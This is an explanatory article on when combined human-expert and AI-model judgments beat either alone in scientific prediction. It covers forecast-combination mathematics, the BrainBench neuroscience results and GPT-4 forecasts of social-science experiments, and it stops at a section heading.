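# Human-AI complementarity in scientific prediction and evaluation

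## When a combined prediction beats both the expert and the model

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a judgment that draws on both a person and an AI model is more accurate than the better of the two alone. In research, the person is usually an expert, and the judgment is usually a forecast or an assessment, such as whether an experiment will find an effect and how large it will be, whether a published finding will replicate in another laboratory, or whether a manuscript contains a serious error. Scientists have long made these judgments for one another as reviewers, advisers and members of funding panels. Large language models now make them too, and on some of these tasks they outperform specialists.

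Specialists can improve a combined prediction even when a model outperforms them. In an early test on neuroscience, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that adding an expert's judgment improved every team of language models tested, although the models alone outperformed the experts alone. Whether the combination helps depends on which cases each side gets wrong, and on whether anything about a case shows which to trust.

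### What counts as a gain

Complementarity in the strict sense means that the combined judgment is more accurate than either the human's or the AI's alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the team's loss (its average error over a set of test cases) must be strictly lower than both the human's loss and the AI's.

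Superiority means that the model alone is more accurate on average than the experts it is compared with. It neither implies complementarity nor rules it out. A gain over the expert means that the combined judgment is more accurate than the expert working alone. This is much easier to achieve than complementarity, because an expert who copies every answer from a better model will show a large gain while contributing nothing.

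*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a set of experiments in which AI help made people more accurate on two tasks, but people with that help beat the AI alone on only one. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. The help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points but left them 4 points below the AI alone. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people who classified pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help, which is complementarity because the combination beat both the people and the AI.

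The hotel pattern is typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, measuring each in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. Most of those AI systems predate chatbots. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a similar gain of 0.53 over humans alone across 1,955 comparisons, and a loss of 0.35 against the better member. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for this second analysis, with only small human checks, and results vary a great deal between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not test whether the combination beat both the human and the AI.

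When a study omits or ignores the model's accuracy on its own, readers can easily mistake a gain over the expert for a gain over both. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies reporting that AI explanations improve a team's performance, and found that in all of them the AI alone was significantly more accurate than the team. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the same criticism of the wider literature. It argues that people in such studies could have done better by always following the AI's advice, so the reason for involving them is unclear.

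The terminology is inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy" and a gain over the human alone "human augmentation", which distinguishes the two results. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define complementarity as teams outperforming "either humans alone or AI systems alone", which could describe either result. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, use the word for an improvement on the human alone. They say so openly, and this usage suits their question, but someone who reads only the title will expect a stronger result.

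### One hundred yes-or-no judgments

Suppose an expert and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, for instance whether each of 100 findings will replicate.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The model scores 80 and the expert 65, but the expert is right on 10 questions that the model gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 90.

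The table also shows error correlation, which is how much the model and the expert tend to miss the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, a model that misses 20 percent and an expert who misses 35 percent would both be wrong on about 7 questions in 100. Here they are both wrong on 10, a mild correlation of about 0.16 on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A higher correlation would move questions from the "only the expert right" cell to the "both wrong" cell, which would lower the ceiling of 90.

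Nobody has a perfect rule for choosing between the expert and the model, so what matters is how good an imperfect rule has to be. The expert and the model give the same answer on 65 questions, so a rule that picks between them cannot correct the 10 errors they share. (A rule could contradict them whenever they agree, but it would lose 55 right answers to correct 10.) On the other 35 questions, always siding with the model gets 25 right, so a rule beats the model only if it gets more than 25 of them right.

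We can also see this by counting overrides, the questions on which the rule uses the expert's answer instead of the model's. If the rule overrides the model 12 times and is right in 8, it gains 8 questions, loses 4 and finishes at 84. If it overrides 20 times, correcting all 10 of the model's correctable errors but also replacing 10 correct answers with wrong ones, it finishes at 80, where the model started. The expert is right in only 10 of the 35 disagreements, or 29 percent, so overriding at random will lose. To beat the model, the rule must use information that picks out disagreements in which the expert is right more than half the time.

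Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that, whenever the AI is more accurate than the human and the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the final decisions beat both the human and the AI exactly when the human's overrides are right more often than wrong. They checked this condition on seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In four of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than the doctors alone but not more accurate than the AI. For example, radiologists reading knee scans overrode the AI 440 times to keep their own reading. They were right in 202 of those cases and wrong in 238, and their final accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 76 percent on their own and 80 percent for the AI.

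Combining judgments worked much better for spinal X-rays. Orthopaedists scored 79 percent alone and the AI scored 78, while the final decisions scored 88, though the study had only seven doctors and 12 images. When these doctors kept their own answer despite the AI's disagreement, they were right 45 times out of 54. They also sometimes changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed, which corrected 10 errors but made 16 correct answers wrong. In a larger study of video clips from bowel examinations, such changes corrected 245 errors and made 173 correct answers wrong. Reconsidering can therefore sometimes correct errors that the person and the AI share, which choosing between their answers cannot do, but it is unreliable.

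The obvious clue for deciding when to override is confidence. If the expert is 95 percent sure and the model 55 percent, it seems sensible to go with the expert. This works only so far as the numbers mean something. A judge has good calibration if stated confidence matches accuracy, so that predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. (Yáñez and colleagues, among others, use the word more loosely, for accuracy that rises with confidence.)

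Good calibration on both sides does not guarantee that combining predictions will help. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show that any fixed rule for turning two judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate judge, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. An expert's 80 percent is an average over all the questions on which the expert felt that sure. It may not hold for the smaller set on which the model disagrees, and those are the only questions where the rule has to choose between them. Guaranteeing a gain therefore requires knowing something about how the two sets of judgments relate, not just that each is calibrated. One safe option remains, in which one judge steps in only to fix the other's obvious mistakes.

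Real tables of this kind exist, but they use paid online raters instead of experts. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when checking AI systems for safety. The model was right on 65.3 percent and committees of three raters on 62.5 percent. Only the humans were right on 12.7 percent of the questions and only the model on 15.5 percent, so always choosing the better answer would have scored 78.0 percent. Shi and colleagues then tried many rules that pick an answer by confidence. Even with the best rule for each setup, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. In a separate collection of tasks, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that humans were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of items,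 but combining the two gained only 0.4 points over the model. In both studies, a combination could have done better, but there was little to indicate which source was right on a given question.

### Averaging two estimates

Many scientific forecasts are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers. For example, a forecaster may predict an effect size, meaning how much an experimental treatment changed the measured outcome. The average of two numerical estimates can be more accurate than both on a single case, which isn't possible when choosing between two answers. If the model's estimate is 3 points too high and the expert's is 2 points too low, their average is only half a point too high.

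Averaging is a simple form of aggregation, which means combining separate judgments by a formula, without the judges consulting each other. The classic treatment, *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), combined two statistical forecasts of airline traffic and involved no expert. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) credits Bates and Granger, along with D. J. Reid, with the first general mathematical model for combining forecasts optimally. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints Bates and Granger's month-by-month example for the passenger miles flown in 1953. The two methods had mean squared errors (the average of the squared misses) of 196 and 188, while the plain average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150.

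The improvement came from months when the two forecasts missed in opposite directions. In July one forecast was 24 too high and the other was 10 too low, so their average was only 7 too high. In March both were too low, by 18 and 24, so their average was 21 too low, which was worse than the better forecast. Over the whole year the two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.56, which is fairly high, but they still differed enough for averaging to cut the error by a fifth.

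Bates and Granger's contribution was to work out the best weights. Assume that both estimates are unbiased, so that neither runs too high or too low on average. Let m be the typical spread (the standard deviation) of the model's errors, e that of the expert's errors, and r the correlation between them. If the expert gets weight w and the model the remaining 1 − w, the error variance of the combination, which is the square of its spread, equals

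w²e² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rme.

The first two terms are each judge's own contribution. The third is the price of erring together, and it shrinks as r falls. The value of w that makes the whole expression smallest is

w = (m² − rme) / (m² + e² − 2rme).

The denominator is positive in every case of interest, so the fraction is positive only when the numerator is, which requires r to be below m/e. An expert who is as accurate as the model (m/e = 1) deserves some weight at any correlation below 1. An expert whose errors have twice the model's spread deserves weight only if the correlation is below 0.5. A less accurate expert can still deserve weight, but the correlation must be lower.

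If a model has error spread 1 and an expert has error spread 1.5, the expert should get positive weight only when the correlation between their errors is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At a correlation of 0.2, the expert's best weight is 0.26, which reduces the error variance from the model's 1 to 0.82. A plain average, which gives the expert a weight of 0.5, reduces it only to 0.96. At a correlation of 0.7, the expert's best weight is −0.04, which moves the model's estimate slightly away from the expert's, but the gain is too small to matter. A plain average raises the variance to 1.34, about a third higher than the model's alone.

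For this pair, a plain average improves on the model only when the correlation is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.67, the expert's prediction still contains useful information, but giving it equal weight makes the result worse than the model's prediction alone. A study that finds no improvement from a plain average may therefore be wrong to conclude that the experts had nothing to add, since a different weight might have helped.

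The best weights depend on m, e and r, which have to be estimated from past cases. Economic forecasters, who have the longest experience with combining predictions, keep finding that plain averages beat the supposedly optimal weights, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Liu and Vasnev attribute part of the puzzle to errors that carry over from one period to the next, which make the standard way of estimating the weights inefficient. Predictions about separate experiments may not have that problem, but experts often forecast only a few dozen outcomes, and a correlation estimated from so few is rough. With a new kind of experiment, there may be no record of the model's accuracy at all, and Byun and Wilder show that this leaves much less room for a guaranteed gain. A sensible compromise is to rely mainly on the better predictor and give the other a modest weight, unless there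 is enough data to justify giving it more.

### How large a gap in accuracy a combination can bridge

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2022) presents the first full statistical model of human-machine combinations that includes both sides' confidence and the correlation between them. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers), addresses a simpler version of the problem. It combines a machine's probabilities with a human's answer, without the human's confidence.

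The 2022 model covers choices among labels, such as "bear" or "oven" for a blurred photograph. It assumes that the human and the machine each have a score for every possible label. On average, the correct label scores higher than the others, and the better the judge, the larger the difference. The human's and machine's scores for a label may also rise and fall together, and the correlation between the two judges measures how strongly they do. The machine's scores are available directly, as probabilities. Humans name one label and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, so the model treats these answers as rough indications of a hidden score. Once fitted to images with known answers, the model can use both judgments to compute the most probable label for a new image.

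Steyvers and colleagues tested combined predictions on 4,800 distorted photographs, using about 29,000 answers from 145 people and the predictions of five image-recognition networks trained to different levels of skill. The judgments of a human and a machine correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans or two machines. A second judge of a different kind therefore adds more new information than a second judge of the same kind, which is the best reason to expect mixed teams to help.

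Their test of complementarity is stricter than the usual one, which only requires a combination to beat its better member. A human-machine pair must also beat a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Across 320 comparisons, it did so only when the human and machine were similarly accurate, within what they call a "relatively narrow band" of differences. According to the theory, some limit on this difference would remain even if the human and machine scores were completely uncorrelated.

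For yes-or-no questions, their formula gives a rough estimate of the band. If a machine is right 80 percent of the time, and the correlations are those that Steyvers and colleagues used for their own prediction (0.33 between human and machine, 0.71 between two machines), a human partner has to be right about 73 percent of the time to be worth more than a second machine. With no correlation between human and machine, 64 percent would be enough.

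The ordinary test, beating the single better member, is easier to pass, and its condition is another form of the one for the airline forecasts. The weaker judge deserves positive weight as long as the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker judge's strength to the stronger's, just as r had to be below m/e. But the gain can be small. For the expert and the model in the table above, at 65 and 80 percent, the same formula gives a combined accuracy of 80.2 percent with a correlation of 0.33, and 82.3 percent with no correlation. Both figures assume the best possible use of both sides' confidence, and both are far below the 90 percent that perfect choice would reach. When the gap in accuracy between the two judges is this wide, complementarity may well exist but be too small for an ordinary study to detect.

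There is a further limit when people receive a model's advice and then decide for themselves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who uses the AI's advice imperfectly. When the human and the AI share much of their knowledge, complementarity exists only in a middle range of AI ability. Below that range, misuse of the AI's advice does more harm than the advice does good, and above it, the AI does better without human changes to its answers. The range narrows as the shared knowledge grows. The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis fit the prediction about strong AI. Adding humans produced a loss of 0.54 against the AI alone where the AI was better, while adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the humans alone where the humans were better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves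 on it.

Correct weighting would not produce losses of that size, because a formula can always match the better predictor by giving the other a weight of zero. In more than 95 percent of the systems in that meta-analysis, a human made the final decision, so the losses are evidence about how people use advice, but they do not show that the people had no information to add.

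## Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

The finding that an expert can improve any team of language models comes from a test called BrainBench. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure whether models can predict an experiment's outcome. Most scientific tests for language models only measure recall of existing knowledge.

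### Two versions of one abstract

Each BrainBench question starts with the abstract of a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* paper. An editor changes the results and leaves the background and methods alone. The edit might swap the roles of two brain regions, or turn "decreases" into "increases". The editor has to change every mention of the finding, so that the new version is false but doesn't contradict itself. The test-taker reads both versions and picks the one with the real results, so guessing scores 50 percent on average.

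Neuroscientists among the paper's co-authors wrote 200 of these questions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote another 100, which people then checked. Luo and colleagues based their main results on the 200 written by neuroscientists, while Yáñez and colleagues used only the 100 written by GPT-4.

Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. They kept 171 after removing those who failed attention checks, never touched the rating sliders or admitted to cheating. The remaining participants averaged ten years of experience. A quarter were faculty, and most of the rest were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Each answered nine questions, six from the first set and three from the second, and rated their confidence and expertise on each from 1 to 100. The analysis excluded answers about studies that the participant recognised.

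### How a language model picks an abstract

Nobody asks the model which version is real. The test instead measures how well the model predicts the wording of each one. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity condenses those probabilities into one number for the whole passage:

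PPL = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here t is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities to get a typical probability per token, then inverts it. A perplexity of 2 means the actual tokens typically had a probability of one half, and 10 means one tenth. Text has a high perplexity when the model gave its tokens low probabilities. The model's "choice" is the version with the lower perplexity.

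Luo and colleagues give the example of a real abstract with a perplexity of 1.459 and an altered one with a perplexity of 2.173. The typical token had a probability of 0.69 in the real version and 0.46 in the altered one, so the model's choice counts as correct. Its confidence is the difference between the two perplexities, here 0.714. If the difference were 0.05, the choice would be the same, but the confidence would be very low.

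The two versions are identical up to the first altered word, so the whole gap comes from that word and what follows it. The probabilities of these words depend on all the earlier text, including the methods. To test how much this context matters, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences containing altered results, and accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when they mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience. The models therefore relied on the details of the particular study and were not just detecting clumsy edits, which would have been just as visible in a single sentence.

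Luo and colleagues checked whether accuracy rises with the perplexity gap. They sorted each model's answers into 20 groups from the smallest gap to the largest, and accuracy rose across the groups for all 15 models. The experts' accuracy also rose with their own confidence ratings. This is calibration only in a loose sense, because a perplexity gap is not a probability, and a gap of 0.7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of being right. A formula for combining judgments can still use the gaps, since it can be fitted to past cases to determine how much weight a gap of a given size should get.

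### The models' lead over the experts

The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent on the 200 expert-written questions, compared with 63.4 percent for the experts. Every model beat the expert average, and the models led in all five branches of neuroscience that the journal covers. The models were versions of Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral, released in 2022 and 2023. Size made little difference above about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Versions tuned for conversation scored a few points lower than the original versions. When Luo and colleagues trained one of the smaller models further on 20 years of neuroscience papers, its score rose from 83 to 86 percent.

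The experts' 63 percent accuracy is only 13 points better than guessing. One reason may be that the questions came from all over neuroscience, so someone who studies memory might have had to judge a study of nerve repair. Luo and colleagues found that the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise were right 66.2 percent of the time, but that fifth included ratings as low as about 50 out of 100. The models clearly outperform trained neuroscientists across the field, but it is less certain how well they would do against people predicting experiments in their own narrow specialty.

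Models can do well on BrainBench without reading as people do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that small models trained on neuroscience text with the order reversed matched or beat the experts, and presents this as evidence that language models learn patterns of any kind, whether or not they resemble human language. A follow-up, *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), corrected errors in that experiment and found no significant difference in score between models trained forwards and backwards. Models most likely succeed by learning statistical associations between methods, brain regions and results across more papers than anyone could read. This doesn't make their predictions less accurate, but it makes it plausible that they go wrong on different studies than neuroscientists do.

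### Whether the models had memorised the answers

A model that had seen the real abstract in training would find its text easy to predict, even if it could not have predicted the study's results. In one check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, with how far the file-compression program zlib could shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

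This check is weaker than it looks, because it gave mostly the same readings for scientific papers that were definitely in a model's training data as for papers that were definitely not. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store papers that appear only once in the training data as general patterns, not word for word. If so, the check can detect a famous speech but may miss an abstract that the model was trained on only once.

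The dates are better evidence that the abstracts were not in the training data. The training data for Galactica, Llama 2 and Falcon ended between July and December 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. Some of the papers could have been online earlier as preprints, in which case abstracts from early 2023 should have been easier for the models than those from late 2023. But for the three largest models, the correlation between publication date and difficulty was within 0.03 of zero.

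Luo and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out all preprints and all BrainBench abstracts. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63 percent, about the same as the experts. The largest, with 774 million, scored 72 percent, beating the experts by about 9 points, compared with 18 for far larger models. Since these small models could not have seen the answers, memorisation is unlikely to explain why models beat the experts.

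### Adding an expert to the models

Yáñez and colleagues combined the experts' and models' answers with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers. For one expert and one model, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b_H·x_H + b_M·x_M.

The result, p, is the probability that the first of the two versions is the real one. The expert's input, x_H, is the confidence rating, positive if the expert chose the first version and negative if the expert chose the second. The model's input, x_M, is the perplexity gap, signed the same way. The regression fits the weights b_H and b_M using questions whose answers are known, and b₀ is a constant. Each additional team member adds a term.

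In an invented example, the weights are 0.02 for each point on the expert's slider and 3 for each unit of the model's perplexity gap, and b₀ is zero. An expert picks the first version with confidence 80, which contributes +1.6. The model picks the second with a gap of 0.2, which contributes −0.6. The sum is 1.0, p is 0.73, and the team sides with the expert. If the model's gap were 0.7, it would contribute −2.1, p would be 0.38, and the team would side with the model. The regression therefore overrides the model when the two disagree and the expert's weighted confidence is larger.

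The experiment used three chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The experts gave 503 answers to the 100 questions written by GPT-4, or about five per question. Three models and one human can form 15 teams, counting each member alone as a team. For each question, Yáñez and colleagues fitted the team's weights on the other 99.

The "human" in these teams is a composite of different experts. Each expert answered only about three of the 100 questions, so the regression assigns a single weight to all experts' answers. It cannot distinguish better forecasters from worse ones, and doing so might have made the human contribution more valuable.

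Seven of the 15 teams consisted only of models, and adding an expert made all seven more accurate. Each pair of one expert and one model was more accurate than either member alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. Pairing a model with an expert also gave more accurate predictions than pairing it with another model, even though every model was more accurate than the experts.

The second model adds little because the same questions are hard for different models. Luo and colleagues ranked the questions by difficulty, using the perplexity gap for each model and the share of correct answers for the experts. They then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

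| Questions | Between two models | Between a model and the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 written by GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| 200 written by experts | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The small models in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* had a similar correlation with the experts, 0.12. These numbers probably exaggerate the difference between people and models. Each question had only about five expert answers, so the experts' ranking is noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero. A model's perplexity gap has no such noise. Even so, some of the gap between 0.27 and 0.83 is likely to be real, since adding an expert helped more than adding a second model.

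### What confidence contributes

Yáñez and colleagues then repeated the analysis with every confidence value set to 1, so that the regression used only which version each member had chosen. Teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams without one (P = 0.36). *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, an announcement from Yáñez's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, states that adding a person helped on BrainBench only when the team used confidence ratings.

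If votes aren't weighted by confidence, each member's vote has a fixed weight. A team of two then always gives the answer of the member with the larger weight, so it can't be more accurate than that member alone. The constant b₀ doesn't change this, because the order of the two versions is arbitrary. Larger teams can take a majority vote, but when an expert joins two models as an equal voter, the expert's vote matters only if the models disagree, and models this similar will not disagree often.

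The experts' confidence was informative mainly at the top of the scale. Yáñez and colleagues report accuracy for three bands of the slider:

| Expert's confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 33 | 174 | 63.2% |
| 34 to 66 | 185 | 66.5% |
| 67 to 100 | 144 | 81.9% |

Experts' accuracy hardly differed between low-confidence and moderate-confidence answers, but it was much higher for the 29 percent of answers they gave with high confidence. An expert's judgment is therefore worth considering when the expert is highly confident, especially if the model's perplexity gap is small.

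Confidence values do not always help. Yáñez and colleagues applied the same method to the noisiest of the distorted photographs from the earlier work by Steyvers and colleagues, on which most of the machines beat the people. Adding a person to one or two machines again improved every team, but removing the confidence values did no harm, and machine-only teams did better without them. The image classifiers gave high probabilities to nearly all their answers, so their confidence was little help in telling which ones were right. The images also had 16 possible labels, so a pair's votes could combine in more ways than on a question with two answers.

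More elaborate formulas did not beat the plain regression on BrainBench. One could shrink a member's confidence towards a constant, in case the member was accurate but its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Another let the members' inputs interact. The plain regression beat the Bayesian model of Steyvers and colleagues on the six two-member teams where both methods apply. Yáñez and colleagues think this may be because the Bayesian model needs confidence sorted into a few coarse levels, which discards some of the detail in the slider ratings.

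### How far the result reaches

Yáñez and colleagues say they chose conditions that gave the experts a good chance of contributing, because a far better teammate may leave the human nothing to add. In the extreme case, a model that made no mistakes would gain nothing from a partner. Other models score higher on BrainBench than the three they used. They also picked the GPT-4 questions because the gap between experts and models was smaller on them. Based on the figures in the table above, experts answered about 70 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 63 percent of the questions written by neuroscientists.

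This is a fair way to show that a less accurate expert can improve a more accurate model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often that happens or how large the gain is in ordinary conditions. The yes-or-no formula of Steyvers and colleagues gives a rough estimate for the original 200 questions. An expert who is 63.4 percent accurate can add to the accuracy of a model that scores 81.4 percent only if the correlation between their judgments is below about 0.38. If the combination makes the best possible use of both sides' confidence, the pair reaches 83 percent with no correlation and 82 percent with a correlation of 0.15. One expert would then add between half a percentage point and a point and a half, which would be hard to detect with 100 or 200 questions. The same expert would add less than half a point to a model that scored 95 percent, even with no correlation.

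A group of experts might add more than a single expert. BrainBench has about five expert answers for each question, and their average should be more reliable than any one of them. However, the experiment did not measure what a group would contribute, because no team had more than one human member.

All three models belong to one family and were trained on much the same text, so they are unusually redundant as partners for each other. A second model from a different developer might have compared better with the expert as a partner, but probably not by much, because the average correlation of 0.83 covers 15 models from four families.

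The statistical evidence is weaker than the published P values suggest. The main test compares the accuracies of seven teams that include an expert with those of seven teams that do not (P < 0.0001). It treats the 14 accuracies as if they came from separate experiments, but the same four members and the same 100 questions produced all of them. If the experts were lucky on these questions, all seven of their teams would benefit.

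The error bars also treat the 503 answers as independent, but a model gives one answer per question, and the analysis counts that answer about five times. For a judge who is right 80 percent of the time, the standard error (the typical amount by which chance moves a measured score) is 1.8 points with 503 independent answers and 4 points with 100. The correct figure for a mixed team lies between the two. A better test would repeatedly draw new sets of questions at random from the 100 and count how often each team still did better with the expert than without.

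For the version without confidence, the reported P = 0.36 fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.7. Neither figure proves that the experts' votes were worthless without confidence. Every team with an expert has an exact counterpart without one, but the test does not use this pairing, which could have allowed it to detect smaller differences. The direct comparison of the two versions is more persuasive. Across all the teams, the version with confidence was significantly more accurate.

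### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from July 2023, and models have improved greatly since then. Nobody appears to have repeated the team experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether adding an expert would still improve their predictions.

Repeating the study would not be simple. Luo and colleagues calculated perplexity from the probabilities that a model assigns to a text, which they could obtain only because they had access to the models' internal weights. The developers of the leading commercial models keep those weights private. A researcher could instead ask such a model to state its choice and confidence in words, but this is a different measurement, which Luo and colleagues warn may be less reliable. Recent models have also probably seen the 2023 abstracts in training, along with the many papers that cite them, so a fair test would need abstracts published after each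 model's training ended.

Existing tests of newer models on neuroscience measure skills other than forecasting. *NIBench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-astra with their predecessors on three questions about brain imaging, in which the models judge whether data support particular claims. This is closer to analysing a finished experiment than to forecasting one. A control condition, in which the models judge the same claims without seeing the data, comes closest to forecasting, but three questions are too few to support firm conclusions.

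The closest recent test of prediction, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider area. It contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, including neuroscience, drawn from papers that appeared after March 2025. Fifteen models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were tested with web search switched off. The models answered 14 to 26 percent of the questions correctly, and experts in their own subfields answered about 20 percent correctly. These scores are much lower than those from BrainBench, but the task is much harder. Only 40 percent of the questions are multiple choice. The rest require a written prediction or a number within a set range, so there is no real abstract to recognise.

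On these questions the best models are only slightly ahead of the experts, and combining the two is most likely to help when their accuracy is close. The pattern of confidence differs from that on BrainBench, though, because the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, whereas the experts could tell which outcomes were predictable. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the lowest-rated questions to about 80 percent on the highest-rated. Since they were right on only a fifth of all questions, they could have given the highest rating to at most a quarter of them.

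The models were also more accurate on questions that experts rated as more predictable, but the models' own feasibility ratings did not track their accuracy. An expert could therefore help a laboratory decide which of a model's forecasts to rely on, even without making a better forecast. This would not be complementarity as defined here, because it would not correct any wrong forecasts, but it could keep the laboratory from acting on some of them.

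## Predicting the results of social science studies

Forecasts of social science experiments are usually numbers, so a human-AI team can average its members' forecasts without knowing whose is better. A BrainBench team has to choose between two abstracts, so it needs some sign of which member to believe. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's forecasts, those of a crowd of laypeople, and the average of the two. The average was more accurate than either alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. There is much less evidence on whether experts would add anything.

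### How GPT-4 forecasts an experiment

Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments run on nationally representative samples of Americans. In a survey experiment, researchers divide respondents into groups at random, show the groups different material and ask everyone the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. All 70 experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance. The experiments had 105,165 participants in total and yielded 476 treatment effects.

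Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, the material that one group had seen and a survey question, and had it estimate how that person would answer. They did this for simulated samples of people in every group, then calculated the effects by comparing the groups' simulated answers instead of asking GPT-4 how large the effects would be.

Suppose an experiment tests whether a short message raises support for a carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents simulated by GPT-4 average 58 with the message and 52 without it, so the forecast is an effect of 6 points. The real respondents average 49 and 46, an effect of 3. GPT-4 overestimates support by 9 points in one group and 6 in the other, but its forecast of the effect is only 3 points off because errors shared by both groups cancel out. The model can therefore be quite wrong about how popular the tax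 is and still be useful for predicting the message's effect.

Across the whole archive, GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.85 with the experiments' measured effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data, so GPT-4 was not just recalling published results.

### What a crowd of laypeople added

Hewitt and colleagues also asked laypeople to forecast the experiments, pooled their answers, and took the plain average of the pooled forecast and GPT-4's.

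| Forecast | Correlation with measured effects | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 5.3 points |
| Pooled laypeople | 0.79 | 6.0 points |
| Average of the two | 0.88 | 4.7 points |

The errors are in percentage points, measured after multiplying all the forecasts from one source by a common factor. This rescaling is needed because a correlation doesn't take size into account. If every forecast were exactly twice the true effect, the correlation would be 1, although every forecast would be wrong. Finding the factor requires experiments whose results are already known, so a researcher with a new kind of experiment would have to assume that the old factor still applies.

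After rescaling, the average had an error 11 percent smaller than GPT-4's. The improvement looks smaller when the task is to choose between treatments. If forecasts and effects follow bell-shaped distributions, these correlations imply that GPT-4 would pick the larger of two randomly chosen effects about 82 percent of the time, compared with about 79 percent for the crowd and 84 percent for the average.

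Hewitt and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted the measured effects from both forecasts. The coefficients were 0.35 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for the laypeople, and both were statistically significant. So when GPT-4 made the same forecast for two experiments, the one for which the laypeople expected a larger effect tended to have a larger effect. The coefficients add up to 0.67, so when both forecasts were 3 points higher, the measured effect tended to be only about 2 points higher. This means the forecasts were too spread out.

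This gain did not depend on anyone's confidence, because the average gave the two sources equal weight on every experiment. On BrainBench, by contrast, the experts' votes brought no reliable gain without their confidence ratings. One weakness is that the 476 effects are not independent tests. They come from only 70 experiments, and effects from the same experiment often share a topic and a control group.

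### How much the two forecasts erred together

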